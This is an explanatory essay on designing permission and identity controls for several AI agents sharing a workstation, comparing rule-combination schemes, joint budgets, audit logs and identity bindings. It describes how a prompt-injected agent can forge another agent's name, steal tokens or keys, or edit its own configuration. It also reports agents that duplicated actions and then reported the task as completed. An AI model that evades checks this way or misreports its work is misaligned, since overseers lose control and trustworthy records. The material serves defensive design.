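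SafeClaw can also keep the rules for all agents in one file, with an agent's name on each rule. One of its sample policies shows how easily rules can end up in the wrong order. The coder and reviewer may both read the source folder, and both have a rule against reading `.env` files, which often hold passwords. The coder's denial comes before its permission to read the folder, but the reviewer's comes after. The reviewer can therefore read any `.env` file in that folder, despite the rule against it, if the wildcard in the permission covers hidden files.

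### Denials that always win

In Cedar, a policy language from Amazon, the order of policies doesn't matter. Its engine evaluates every policy against a request and allows the request if at least one `permit` policy applies and no `forbid` policy does. Otherwise it denies the request, including when no policy applies. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* describes the same procedure in Amazon's platform for running agents.

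Written as a formula, this differs from intersection in one symbol:

effective = (shared allow ∪ agent allow) − (shared deny ∪ agent deny)

The release agent gets {read, write, run}. It can't send, because the shared denial takes precedence, but it keeps `write` from the shared allow list because permissions from different policies are cumulative. An operator who moves allow lists unchanged from OpenClaw to a Cedar engine may therefore give agents more permissions than they had.

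Cedar's designers chose this procedure partly to make policies easier to read. Someone reading a `forbid` policy knows its effect without checking any permissions, including ones added later. Under numeric priority, a reader would have to check every rule with a higher number.

Anthropic's Claude Code and the coding agent Kiro use similar methods. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules. In Anthropic's example, a rule that denies all commands beginning with `aws` blocks `aws s3 ls` even if a more specific rule allows exactly that command. Kiro's *Permissions* describes rules from several sources, including the company's administrator, the user, the project and the agent's own profile. No source outranks the others, and a denial from any of them blocks the action. Administrators can write rules that deny or ask, but not rules that allow.

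A legitimate exception then has to go inside the denial. The data company Redpanda uses Cedar in a product for controlling agents, and its *Manage Access Policies* recommends putting the prohibition in the main clause and the exemption in an `unless` clause. The developer could forbid sending unless the requester is the release agent. The release agent could then send because it has a permission to do so. Kiro's rules have a similar-looking `exclude` field, but it exempts particular files or commands, not agents.

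The workstation's lists have now produced four different results:

| Way of combining | What the release agent may do |
|---|---|
| Replacement of the whole policy | read, run, send |
| Intersection | read, run |
| Priority, with the denial in the user tier | read, write, run, send |
| Priority, with the denial in the administrator tier | read, write, run |
| Separate file without the shared denial | read, run, send |
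| Separate file with the denial at the top | read, run |
| Denial always wins | read, write, run |

If the developer intended an exception, the right answer is {read, run, send}. Two of the methods produce it, but they ignore all the shared denials, including any the developer adds later.

### Rules that drop out

All these calculations assume that every rule is applied, but an error can prevent that. Suppose a Cedar policy forbids access to anything tagged "confidential", but some files have no tags. Reading a missing tag causes an error, and Cedar skips any policy that produces an error, so this one doesn't block access to the untagged files. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that caused an error, but worried that adding one faulty policy to an application with 100 working ones could stop the whole application. Cedar instead reports the errors with each decision, so an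 application can choose to be stricter.

Redpanda is stricter and denies the request if a `forbid` policy produces an error. The same mistake would block everyone from the untagged files, so Redpanda also won't save a policy that reads a tag without first checking that it exists. Denying on error seems the better choice for a shared prohibition, for the same reasons that favour denial by default.

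Gemini CLI can ignore a whole tier of rules. On Linux and macOS, it skips the standard folder of administrator policies unless the root account owns the folder and nobody else can write to it. This check prevents ordinary users from adding rules to the highest tier. But if an administrator sets the folder's permissions carelessly, the denial at 5.000 no longer applies and the release agent's permission at 4.200 takes effect again.

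Rules can also fail without warning because of the names they contain. Agents often get tools from MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools through a common protocol. If a server's name contains an underscore, Gemini CLI parses it incorrectly, and a rule for that server may then fail silently. Claude Code warns at startup about a deny rule that names an unknown tool, unless the name contains an underscore.

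In Redpanda, a rule doesn't apply to an agent's requests if it names the wrong requester. A policy for the service account that Redpanda creates for an agent has no effect on the agent's own requests, and Redpanda's interface marks it as not in effect. An agent acting for a person makes its requests as that person, so a prohibition that names only the agent won't apply to those requests.

Catching these faults requires testing the agents as well as reading the policy. OpenClaw recommends sending each agent a message that would require a forbidden tool and confirming that the agent can't use it. The developer could have the research, coding and release agents each try to send a harmless file, and repeat the test whenever the shared rules change.

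### Exceptions and prohibitions

Intersection left the release agent unable to do its job, and replacement let it escape a prohibition. Better software wouldn't remove this conflict. A rule for a single agent can make a legitimate exception to a shared denial only if it can override that denial, and the same kind of rule can then exempt the wrong agent.

When an agent's own rules can only tighten the shared ones, the developer has to make an exception by changing the shared rules and the other agents' rules. To let the release agent publish, for example, the developer must take `send` off the shared deny list and deny it to the research and coding agents separately. With *n* agents, one exception turns a single denial into *n* − 1 denials, and any agent added later starts without one. Shared allow lists have a similar weakness under intersection, because they must contain every action that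 any agent needs. On the workstation, the shared list can be no smaller than R ∪ C ∪ L, the same union that made a common policy dangerous, so most of the protection comes from the agents' own lists.

Saltzer and Schroeder's case for denial by default also favours tighten-only schemes, because the release agent fails the first time it tries to publish. But a developer with a release due in an hour may fix the failure by deleting the shared denial, which would also let the agent that reads strangers' web pages send files. A tighten-only scheme needs a convenient way to make exceptions, or people will weaken the baseline to get their work done.

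Schemes that allow exceptions differ in how deliberate an exception has to be. Under replacement, a developer can create one by accident, as happened when denying the release agent `write` gave it back `send`. Under numeric priority, someone has to write a rule that allows the action, but they may not know about the denial it overrides, or the denial may be added later. If the developer responds to an attack by denying `send` at priority 4.100, every agent with an older rule allowing it at 4.200 can still send.

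The most defensible arrangement keeps exceptions with the shared rule and lets the agents' own rules only tighten:

effective = (shared allow ∩ agent allow) − ((shared deny − exceptions for this agent) ∪ agent deny)

If the only exception is `send` for the release agent, that agent's permissions are {read, run, send}. The coding agent still can't send, and a new shared denial applies to every agent at once. Redpanda's `unless` clause and an administrator's allow rule in Gemini CLI both handle denials this way. Each exception is listed with the shared rules, so whoever maintains the baseline can see it and has to agree to it.

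That takes extra time, because the release agent's owner has to ask someone else for a change. The list of exceptions can also grow until the prohibition has little effect. If half the agents are exempt, the prohibition isn't really shared, and it would be clearer to put it in the rules of the agents that need it.

Some prohibitions should apply to every agent without exception. Redpanda ships with a built-in policy that forbids all agents from creating or revoking credentials and from disabling the switches that shut agents down. Customers can't edit this policy, and it overrides any permission that conflicts with it.

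## Controls that all agents must share

A developer can write separate rules for what each agent may read, write, run and send, with some duplication. Other controls work only if all agents share them. Some of these govern a single shared resource, such as the network port on which the harness accepts connections, and others limit the combined actions of several agents.

### Settings that belong to the whole process

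OpenClaw can run several agents through one process, the gateway, which accepts connections either from other machines or only from the machine it runs on. The agents share the gateway's listening address, so a developer who opens it to let a remote laptop reach the coding agent also opens it for a research agent that should be closed to outside connections.

OpenClaw's May 2026 design note set a criterion for such cases. A section of the policy may contain agent-specific rules only if its evidence carries an agent identifier or OpenClaw can attribute it to an agent "without guessing". Evidence here means the settings that a policy check reads. The note applied the criterion like this:

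| Section | Agent-specific rules? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and workspace | Yes | The settings already identify the agent |
| Models | Once mapped | An agent can have its own choice of model |
| Gateway exposure and authentication | No | They belong to the process |
| Access to private-network addresses | No | It belongs to the runtime |
| Secret providers | Not at first | Agents share them unless a reference to a secret identifies the agent |

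The secrets row shows why guessing would be dangerous. Suppose a rule forbids the research agent to use secrets stored in plain files, and the configuration lists a file-based provider without recording which agents use it. A check that guessed could pass the research agent while it was using the provider, or flag it for another agent's use. Similarly, if a container sandbox's software can't expose a setting that a rule covers, OpenClaw reports the setting as unobservable and doesn't count the rule as met.

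Rules for the gateway, private networks and secret providers still apply to all agents. OpenClaw's current rules let an operator require the gateway to listen only locally, require authentication, keep private-network access off and forbid certain sources of secrets.

The criterion reflects how OpenClaw is built, and another design could divide shared and per-agent controls differently. A developer who needs different exposure for two agents can run two gateways, each with its own address and settings.

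### Reserving a share of a joint limit

The two purchasing agents in Zhou and Zhang's example together exceeded a one-item limit, although each obeyed its own limit. Moving the limit into a shared record is not enough to prevent this. Agent B may check the record after agent A does but before A's purchase is recorded, in which case both agents see that one item remains and both checks pass.

Checking and reserving in a single step, known as atomic reservation, closes this gap. Combined with an identifier for each operation, it works as follows:

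1. Agent A asks to buy the item. The system finds one remaining and reserves it for A, which leaves none.
2. Agent B asks to buy the item. The system refuses, even though B's own rule allows one purchase.
3. The system labels A's purchase, say `order-17`, and sends the order to the shop with that label.
4. If the shop confirms the sale, the reservation becomes a purchase. If the shop confirms that no sale took place, the system releases the item.
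5. If no answer arrives, the item stays reserved. Any retry carries the label `order-17`, so a shop that detects duplicates won't sell a second item.

*Agent libOS* (2026) distinguishes this kind of reservation from a preliminary check, which rejects requests that can't fit but doesn't reserve anything for the requests that pass. Two agents can therefore both pass the check even if there isn't room for both requests.

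Joint limits matter most when the same event prompts many agents to act at once. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a company that tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a day and has fifty purchasing agents, each allowed to place orders of up to $50,000. The agents stay well below the daily limit on an ordinary day, but when a price alert gives all of them a reason to buy, they overdraw it by a factor of 2.4 if only individual orders are checked. A shared ledger keeps the total within the limit. A prompt injection that reaches many agents could have the same effect as the alert. The containment argument assumes that only one agent is compromised, so an operator whose agents read the same material can't rely on individual limits alone.

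### Retries and changed plans

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat an action after a failure, using simulated services for billing, email and similar work. If an action had succeeded and only the confirmation was lost, the strongest models repeated it in 0.5% of runs, because they checked for the result before trying again. If the first request was still on its way, they checked, found nothing, and duplicated the action in 56% of runs. Allowing an identifier on every action that changes something cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%.

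The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed identifiers. None of the 432 retries that kept the original identifier while the first request was still in transit produced a duplicate, but both retries that used a new identifier did. Li therefore recommends that the harness assign one fixed identifier to each intended action and override any that the model supplies. People also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate, since it reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs that produced one.

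Simple duplicate detection relies on recognising the second request as a repeat of the first. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent may respond to a timeout by changing its plan, for example by ordering from another shop, splitting the order in two or switching to a different tool. The new request has a new identifier, and if the agent has switched shops, the second shop has no record of the first order. A harness that assigns identifiers would have to recognise that two different requests serve the same purpose.

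The reservation still works in this case. Because the first order's outcome is unknown, the item stays reserved, and the system refuses the order to the second shop however the agent phrases it. The reservation stops two different orders from using the same allowance, which the identifier can't do because it only stops one order from taking effect twice.

Releasing reservations after a timeout can undo this protection. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which workers A and B split a limit of two payments. B makes its payment. A sends its own, but the response is lost, so the controller treats A as failed and refunds its share. B spends the refund, and then A's payment completes. The workers have now made three payments, one over the limit, although each step looked correct when it happened.

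Under Zhu and Wang's protocol, a payment with an unknown outcome stays charged against the limit until the system receives an authenticated result or proof that nothing happened, or permanently writes off the amount. They prove that the limit holds through crashes, lost messages and late completions, provided that every payment passes through a gateway that enforces the protocol. Their tests used models of the protocol and two processes that they deliberately crashed, not a deployed system.

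If the shop never answers, this caution may leave the purchasing task with no allowance and no purchase until someone asks the shop what happened. For payments, that is usually better than paying twice. For cheap, harmless actions, such as a repeated search, an operator might reasonably accept going somewhat over the allowance.

### Splitting the allowance

An operator can avoid needing a shared counter by dividing the allowance in advance. *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, deducts a child agent's allowance from its parent's budget when the parent hands it work, so the two can't spend the same money. Small arithmetic errors can defeat this protection. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so giving a child minus $10 would have raised the parent's budget by $10. The next version fixed this.

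Splitting a limit helps when agents lose contact with each other. Zhu and Wang show that disconnected agents can keep spending safely only if each already holds an exclusive share. But the parent can't split a limit of one item, so it has to choose one agent as the buyer. If that agent's shop is out of stock, the other agent can't buy until it receives the allowance.

### What *Bounded Agents* proves

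Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* attaches a budget to a session and carries it from each agent to the agents it starts. The budget has ceilings on such things as irreversible effects, computing cost and total potential damage. For the last of these, the infrastructure gives every resource a damage score from 0 to 1. An agent can reach a resource only if the resource lies within its permissions and the score is no higher than what remains:

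remaining = ceiling − consumed

By the first theorem, an agent can never access a resource that its parent, the agent that started it, couldn't access. This holds because the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's. Its ceiling is also no higher, and everything the parent has consumed counts against it, so its remaining budget can't exceed the parent's.

Suppose a parent agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.2, which leaves 0.8. It can still send an external email, scored at 0.78 in Muruaga's sample. A child's ceiling is 70% of its parent's by default, and the 0.2 the parent has used counts against it, so the child starts with 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. That is enough for a shared team document, scored at 0.40, but not for the email.

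The theorem assumes that the infrastructure, not the agent, narrows permissions and tracks consumption, that a child inherits its parent's consumption, and that scores are the same for every agent. It compares an agent only with the parent that started it, not with its siblings. If a parent that has consumed 0.2 starts three children and each uses one document at 0.40, total consumption is 0.2 + 3 × 0.40 = 1.4, above the parent's ceiling of 1.0. Muruaga's system updates consumption atomically before each action, but that prevents the overrun only if all three children count toward the same total.

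A second theorem covers combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing someone outside the company. If every forbidden outcome requires a pair of actions that the policy prohibits, no sequence of approved actions can produce one. The list of pairs must be complete and stay fixed during the session. The system must also check requests one at a time, so that two agents can't each perform half of a pair at the same moment. In one benchmark, the system blocked all 544 data-theft attacks with the full list, but 39.9% succeeded when a single pair was missing.

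The system keeps a separate history of actions for each session. In Muruaga's own tests, it did not stop an attack that read a document in one session and sent it in another. A rule against combining two actions can therefore cover the workstation's research and release agents together only if they share a session or the system joins their histories.

### One log for every agent

If an unexpected package appears on the registry, the developer may need to trace it back through the release agent and the coding agent's edit to a note that the research agent wrote. That is easier with one ordered log that records the agent in every entry than with three logs timestamped by different clocks. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a sample entry whose fields include the agent's name and version, the user, the tool, its arguments and the permission it relied on. Whether an entry records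 the right agent depends on how the system identifies its agents.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes such a log, which records every authentication result and every decision about a tool, including refusals. A refused request to publish could be the first sign that someone has hijacked the research agent.

The system links the entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from some data, and even a small change to the data gives a different fingerprint. For entry number *n*:

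hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), n, contents of entry n)

H is the hash function. If someone changes entry 40, its recomputed hash no longer matches the stored one. Replacing the stored hash as well breaks the link to entry 41. Deleting entry 40 leaves a gap in the numbering. Anyone who recomputes the chain from the start will find the first break.

Someone who controls the whole log can get around this by changing entry 40 and recomputing every later hash. They can also cut entries off the end, since the shorter chain is still valid. To detect either, the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash where that person can't alter it.

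A hash chain also can't show that an entry is true or that every action was logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes another log of this type, lists completeness as a non-goal. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to a coding harness and made the harness falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, in another 14 it added a sentence that the model never wrote, and the chain verified in all 28.

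Finding such gaps requires a second record that the harness doesn't write. Dai and colleagues logged the traffic between harness and model separately, then compared that log with the harness's own record. In one set of tests, the comparison exposed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean records. None of the sixteen agent frameworks they examined kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

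The second record should also identify the agent. In Zhao's example, an agent's signed log passes verification and lists three emails, while the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the account. The gateway recorded only the account, so an auditor can't tell which of these happened.

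Muruaga's system blocks any action when it can't reach the log, so every action it approves has an entry. This guarantee is stronger than a hash chain's, but it covers only actions that pass through the enforcement point.

A shared log also collects sensitive material from every agent, so if the research agent could read it, it might find documents that its own policy denies it. *aiAuthZ* encrypts the contents of entries and erases them after a set period. The hash chain can still be verified afterward because the hashes cover fingerprints of the contents, not the encrypted text.

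### Keeping agents away from the rules

The workstation's matrix gave no agent access to the policy file, because an agent that can edit the shared rules can remove every other restriction. File ownership is one way to enforce this. On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI accepts its standard folder of administrator rules only if root alone can write to it, so an agent running under the developer's ordinary account can't change those rules. The developer's own rules are in their home folder, where a shell command running under the same account can normally change them. A denial that must hold even if an agent is hijacked therefore belongs in the administrator's folder.

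Gemini CLI ignores a folder that fails this check, so the administrator's denials in it don't take effect. Refusing to start seems safer for a folder whose main purpose is to hold prohibitions, although it would stop everyone's work until someone corrects the ownership.

Gemini CLI also accepts administrator rules from other locations, named in a system settings file or when the program starts, and doesn't check who owns those locations. It ignores them if the standard folder contains any policy files, so an administrator can prevent their use by putting a policy file there.

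OpenClaw's agents could once change the program's configuration through a tool reserved for the owner's sessions. A list of protected settings was meant to limit these changes, but it was incomplete, so a hijacked agent with that tool could weaken the controls on itself. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) describes a first repair, in version 2026.4.20, that added more settings to the list, including those for individual agents.

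The longer list was still incomplete. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), the program's settings had outgrown a list that people maintained by hand. Version 2026.4.23 reversed the approach and let agents change only a few settings, mostly for prompts and models. Changes are denied by default, so when developers add a new setting, agents can't change it until someone decides that they may.

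OpenClaw has since removed that tool's ability to change configuration. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, agents now request lasting changes through a separate tool, which turns each request into one of a fixed set of operations and checks the agent's current authority. A person must approve the change in a restricted session, but permitted changes need no approval in a session with full access, which can be the default.

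OpenClaw recommends denying agents that handle untrusted content access to the original configuration tool, the scheduler and the tools for starting or messaging other sessions. Its list doesn't include the newer tool for requesting configuration changes, so an operator should also run these agents in restricted sessions. This prevents a hijacked agent from changing the configuration without a person's approval.

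## How the system knows which agent is asking

The second premise of the containment argument is that the system ties each request to the agent that made it. It does this through an identity binding. Bindings differ mainly in who could falsify them.

A hostile web page could hijack the workstation's research agent and tell it to pose as the release agent and publish a package. The table ranks six bindings from easiest to hardest to falsify.

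| Identity binding | Who could falsify it | Where the system catches the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| A name that the agent writes in its request | Anyone who can influence what the agent writes | Nowhere |
| A header or environment variable | An agent that can run commands or build its own web requests | Nowhere, if the agent can set the value |
| A name that the harness attaches | Someone who can alter the harness | In the harness |
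| The operating system's record of the calling process | An administrator, or any program under the same account | At the receiving service, if each agent has its own account |
| A signed, short-lived token | Anyone who obtains the token or the key behind it | At the service that verifies the signature |
| Attestation, an inspection of the process before it gets a credential | Someone who controls the inspecting service, or a process that looks the same to it | At the inspecting service, before it issues a credential |

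The ranking holds only if the operator has set up each binding properly. For example, a signed token in a folder that every agent can read is easier to misuse than a name that the harness attaches.

### Names that the agent supplies

In the simplest arrangement, each tool call has a field for the agent's name, and the model fills it in. The hijacked research agent writes `release` in the field, and the enforcement point looks up the release agent's rules and allows the publication. No alarm is raised because every component has worked as designed. SafeClaw relies on the agent name in each request, so a developer who uses it should make sure that ordinary code fills in the name and the model can't.

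Agents that contact each other over a network have the same problem. In Google's Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), each agent has a descriptive card. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that the identities on these cards are self-declared, and cites a 2025 scan by the security firm Knostic that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. MCP now has an optional authorization layer, and Zhou and Zhang note that both protocols standardise how endpoints authenticate. But an endpoint may be a whole harness, so a server could trace a request to the developer's workstation without identifying which of the three agents made it.

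A harness can instead pass the name in an HTTP header, which is a labelled field sent with a web request, or in an environment variable, which is a named value that a program receives when it starts, so the model doesn't write the name in its tool call. However, an agent that can run shell commands, such as a coding agent, can forge the name in one line by starting a program with a different value, as in `AGENT_NAME=release publish`. An agent that builds its own web requests can set any header. The research agent has no shell, so it would need a web tool that lets it set headers to forge the name.

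An operator can make headers safer by sending all requests through a proxy that deletes any agent name it receives and writes the correct one. The proxy then needs its own way to tell which agent is calling.

### Names that the harness or operating system supplies

The harness can identify which agent produced a tool call because it sent that agent's prompt to the model and received the reply. It can attach the agent's name at that point, in code that the model's output doesn't control. If the research agent tries to publish something and writes in its tool call that the call comes from the release agent, the harness treats those words as ordinary text. The enforcement point applies the research agent's rules and blocks the publication.

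For several agents in one harness, having the harness label each request with the agent's name is probably the best first choice, since it requires no keys. But the name has no meaning outside the harness. The public package registry, for instance, receives only a publishing token. Even when the harness labels a shell command with the right agent's name, it can't control what name the command gives to another service.

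The operating system can identify callers that are separate processes. When one program connects to another on the same machine through a local socket, the system can report the caller's process number and user account, and the caller can't change that record without administrator rights. Suppose a local service holds the publishing token and accepts requests only from an account called `release-agent`. If the research agent runs under its own account, the service rejects its requests, whatever name they contain.

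On the workstation, however, the operating system reports the developer's account for all three agents, so the local service cannot detect the false claim. *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of NIST, the US standards institute, warns that agents with a local user's account can also impersonate the user. An outside service may then be unable to tell whether the developer or an agent acted.

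### Session keys and group identifiers

A selector is an identifier that picks out a session, file or group, while a credential is evidence that the caller has a right to something. In a hotel, the room number is a selector and the room key is a credential. Code that accepts a selector as a credential lets callers choose their own permissions.

OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls the session key "a routing selector, not an authorization token". A main session's key, such as `agent:public:main`, contains the agent's name, so anyone who knows the name can work out the key. OpenClaw authenticates callers to its gateway separately, for example with a token, a password or a paired device. This check shows that a caller may use the gateway, but not which agent is asking. A program that runs on the same machine and has the shared token or password can make internal requests without presenting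 a device identity.

The OpenClaw project treats everything behind one gateway as a single zone of trust, and it takes no action on security reports that assume a session key should authorize anything. It does promise some boundaries within a gateway, but in two vulnerabilities published in 2026, its code failed to check a caller-supplied identifier against those boundaries.

The first flaw was in a built-in tool called `session_status`. A subagent inside a sandbox could supply another session's key and then inspect or change that session's state, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32918* (2026). OSV's database record, *CVE-2026-32918* (2026), lists a saved choice of model among the things that could be changed and rates the flaw critical, at 9.2 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.3.11 and now enforces the sandbox boundary before it reads or changes session state, according to GCVE's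 *GHSA-wcxr-59v9-rxr8* (2026). The session key still selects a session, but the caller must also have permission to access it.

OSV's *CVE-2026-53863* (2026) records the second flaw, rated medium (6.0). OpenClaw's group policy for tools accepted group identifiers without validating them, so someone who could supply an identifier might get the wrong decision about a tool call. Version 2026.4.25 fixed this. Despite its lower rating, this flaw bears more directly on the second premise, because a false identifier could make the software apply the wrong rules rather than give access to the wrong session, as in `session_status`.

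### Signed tokens in Scion

A service on another machine can't access the harness's internal labels or the workstation's process records, so the request has to include evidence of the agent's identity. A digitally signed token can provide this evidence. The token's issuer uses a private key to compute a signature from the token's contents, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. If someone changes a single character of the contents, verification fails.

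Google's Scion, a system for running agents, has a central service called the Hub that issues a signed token to each agent it sets up. Google Cloud's *Policy & Permissions Reference* lists the token's claims, which are the statements covered by the signature:

| Claim | What it records |
|---|---|
| `sub` | The individual agent |
| `template_id` | The template, and its version, from which the Hub made the agent |
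| `creator_user_id` | The user who requested the agent |
| `grove_id` | The project workspace the agent belongs to |
| `broker_id` | The program that runs the agent, called a broker |
| `iat`, `exp` | When the Hub issued the token and when it expires |

One token therefore identifies an instance, its role and the person it was made for, and a policy can use any of these. In one of Google's examples, an agent made from a security-auditor template may read certain database secrets only if their owner created the agent.

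Suppose the workstation's agents ran under Scion and published through the Hub. The research agent could try to pass as the release agent in three ways:

1. It writes in its request that it is the release agent. The Hub takes the template from the token, finds the research template and denies the request.
2. It edits the template claim in its own token. The signature no longer matches, so the Hub rejects the token before it considers any policy.
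3. It copies the release agent's token. The signature is valid, the claims name the release agent and the Hub allows publication.

A thief can use the copied token until it expires, and Google's sample token lasts 24 hours. A policy can also require that an agent run on a trusted broker, but Google lists hardware evidence of the broker's identity as future work.

### When another agent can read the key

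A bearer token works for whoever presents it. NIST's post points out that bearer tokens and static API keys don't prove identity, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files, markdown files and logs. Agents read these kinds of files.

One remedy, which NIST recommends, is to tie each token to a key. Under a standard called DPoP, the agent uses a private key to sign a proof that accompanies its request. If the research agent copies only the release agent's token, it can't produce the proof, and the service refuses the request.

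A signature can't reliably identify the release agent if the research agent can also read its private key. Suppose the key is in a file in the developer's home folder and the research agent has a tool that can open it. The research agent can then sign a request that the service can't distinguish from the release agent's. A valid signature proves only that the key was used, and the service can't see who else could read the file.

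Short-lived tokens don't solve this, because whoever holds the key may be able to get a new token each time the old one expires. The theft is also hard to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six government agencies, warns that actions under a stolen identity evade audit controls and detection tools tuned to normal behaviour. On the workstation, the log would name the release agent, so the developer would investigate the wrong agent first.

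The developer could keep the key in a separate program, or in a security chip that never reveals it, and have that component sign requests for the release agent. But the component must then determine which agent is asking for a signature, using only the harness's label or the operating system's record. A remote service can use the signature to identify the agent, but only if something on the machine has identified it first.

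### Attestation and agents under one account

Attestation is a way for a process to get its first credential without already having a secret. A trusted service inspects the process and issues a credential based on what it finds. SPIFFE is a standard for naming programs and giving them credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Red Hat's *Zero Trust Workload Identity Manager* describes its two main parts: a central server, which keeps a database of identities and issues them, and a local program on each machine. SPIRE calls the local program an agent, but it has nothing to do with AI agents. The process works like this:

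1. The local program proves to the server which machine it is on, for example with a security chip or an existing certificate.
2. The operator registers each identity with the attributes that a process must have to receive it.
3. A process asks the local program for a credential.
4. The local program inspects the process and compares its attributes with the registered ones.
5. If they match, the process receives a credential for that identity.

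Suppose the operator has registered the release identity for user account 1003, and the research agent runs as account 1001. If the research agent asks for a credential and claims to be the release agent, the local program checks its account and gives it either the research identity or nothing. The research agent therefore has no release credential to present.

CNCFStack, which hosts a copy of SPIRE's documentation, lists the attributes available for ordinary Unix processes. They are the user, the group, any supplementary groups and, if the operator turns on an extra setting, the program's path. (SPIRE calls these attributes selectors, although the process doesn't supply them itself.) On the workstation, the agents have the same user and groups. If *s*(*p*) stands for the attributes of process *p*, SPIRE chooses an identity by applying some rule *f* to *s*(*p*). When

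*s*(research) = *s*(release),

it follows that *f*(*s*(research)) = *f*(*s*(release)), whatever rule the operator writes. Either both agents can get the release identity or neither can.

Adding the program's path helps only if the agents run from different program files, because copies of one harness have the same path. If all three agents run inside a single harness process, inspecting processes can't distinguish them, because there is only one process.

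The operator can have the inspector check more attributes. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* also lists inspection by Docker label or image, by Kubernetes service account and by systemd unit, the entry Linux uses to manage a background service. SPIRL's *Linux systemd Workload Attestor*, documentation for a similar product, explains that checking the service unit can supplement checking the account and program path. A developer could therefore distinguish agents under one account by running each as its own service. But those agents may still be able to read each other's files, so the research agent could copy a credential after the release agent obtains it. Container labels can also be misused, because an agent that is allowed to start containers can start one with the release agent's label.

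Attestation also does not stop prompt injection. The six agencies recommend that agents prove they are running "expected and unmodified code", but a hostile web page changes only the text that a model reads. A hijacked release agent therefore still passes attestation and makes requests under its true identity, so only the limits on its own permissions can contain it.

### SAGA

Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, designed a protocol for agents that belong to different people and contact each other over the internet. Suppose a publishing agent on a company server should accept requests from the developer's release agent but not from the research agent. SAGA would handle this in five steps:

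1. The developer registers each agent with a central service, the Provider. The developer and the Provider both sign a record of the agent's identifier, network address and public keys.
2. The release agent asks the Provider for access to the publishing agent. The Provider checks the publishing agent's contact policy and returns a one-time public key.
3. The two agents open an encrypted connection and verify each other's certificates. The release agent sends its signed record and the one-time key.
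4. The publishing agent verifies the record, and the two agents compute a shared secret.
5. The publishing agent uses the secret to encrypt a token that contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the release agent's public key. The release agent attaches this token to its later requests.

The fourth step uses Diffie–Hellman key exchange. If the release agent's secret number is *x* and the secret half of the one-time key is *y*, the public values are *g*^*x* and *g*^*y*, calculated modulo a large prime. The release agent computes (*g*^*y*)^*x* and the publishing agent computes (*g*^*x*)^*y*. Both equal *g*^(*xy*), which someone who has seen only the public values can't feasibly work out.

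Syros and colleagues ran eight attacks against a working implementation of SAGA. It rejected seven, including the two most relevant here. When an attacker presented another agent's signed record, the receiver found that the record didn't match the attacker's details (step 4). When an attacker presented a token stolen from another agent, the receiver found that the token was for a different public key (step 5). In the eighth attack, a malicious agent used its own valid token, and SAGA accepted its requests until the token expired or reached its request limit.

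The design assumes that private keys stay secret. Syros and colleagues consider an agent that shares its keys with another, and they regard the damage as limited because the recipient gains only the first agent's powers. That limit does little to protect the workstation, where the release agent has the powers that the research agent lacks. SAGA also assumes that the Provider follows the protocol. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (2026) describes the Provider as both the registry and the engine that enforces contact policies, so an attacker who controlled it could ignore those policies when handing out one-time keys.

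The cost depends mostly on how often an agent has to go back to the Provider. For *m* requests, with *Q* requests allowed per token,

total overhead = (round trip to Provider + 7 ms) × ⌈*m* ÷ *Q*⌉,

where 7 ms is the measured time for the cryptography and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. If a round trip takes 93 ms, 100 requests at ten per token add one second in total. At one request per token they add ten seconds, but a stolen key and token would then be good for only one request before the thief had to contact the Provider. With agents and Provider on three continents and ten requests per token, Syros and colleagues estimated an overhead of 0.165 seconds on tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds, which is less than 0.6%.

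### AIP

In Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), an agent attaches a signed token to each tool call. The server checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token covers the tool, so a central service doesn't need to approve each contact. An agent has an identity document, published under a web domain, that lists its public keys. A short-lived agent can use its public key as its identifier instead.

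If the research agent makes up a token in the release agent's name, the server checks it against the release agent's public key and rejects it. But a stolen token works until it expires, because AIP relies on the encrypted connection and other safeguards to prevent theft. SAGA is stricter, since its tokens work only for the agent whose key they contain. Prakash acknowledges that AIP offers no defence if an attacker has the private key.

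Prakash measured the delay on a single computer. AIP added 0.22 ms to a tool call that otherwise took 0.30 ms. In a test where one agent handed work to another, both running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, it added 2.35 ms to a total of 2,749 ms, or 0.086%. SAGA's larger figure includes long-distance network traffic. A SAGA agent's check on each incoming token takes 0.26 ms, about the same as AIP's. Neither result suggests that agents should be left unidentified for the sake of speed.

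AIP rejected all 600 attacks in Prakash's security test, while ordinary signed tokens rejected 67%. These figures are weaker evidence of how well each method identifies agents than they appear. The test repeated six kinds of attack 100 times each, and a signature check gives the same result every time, so the test produced closer to six results than 600. Ordinary signed tokens caught both attacks that involved a false signature or an altered token, and missed only the two that concerned delegation, in which an agent passed work on too many times or gave no reason for passing it on. None of the six attacks used a stolen key or an unexpired stolen token.

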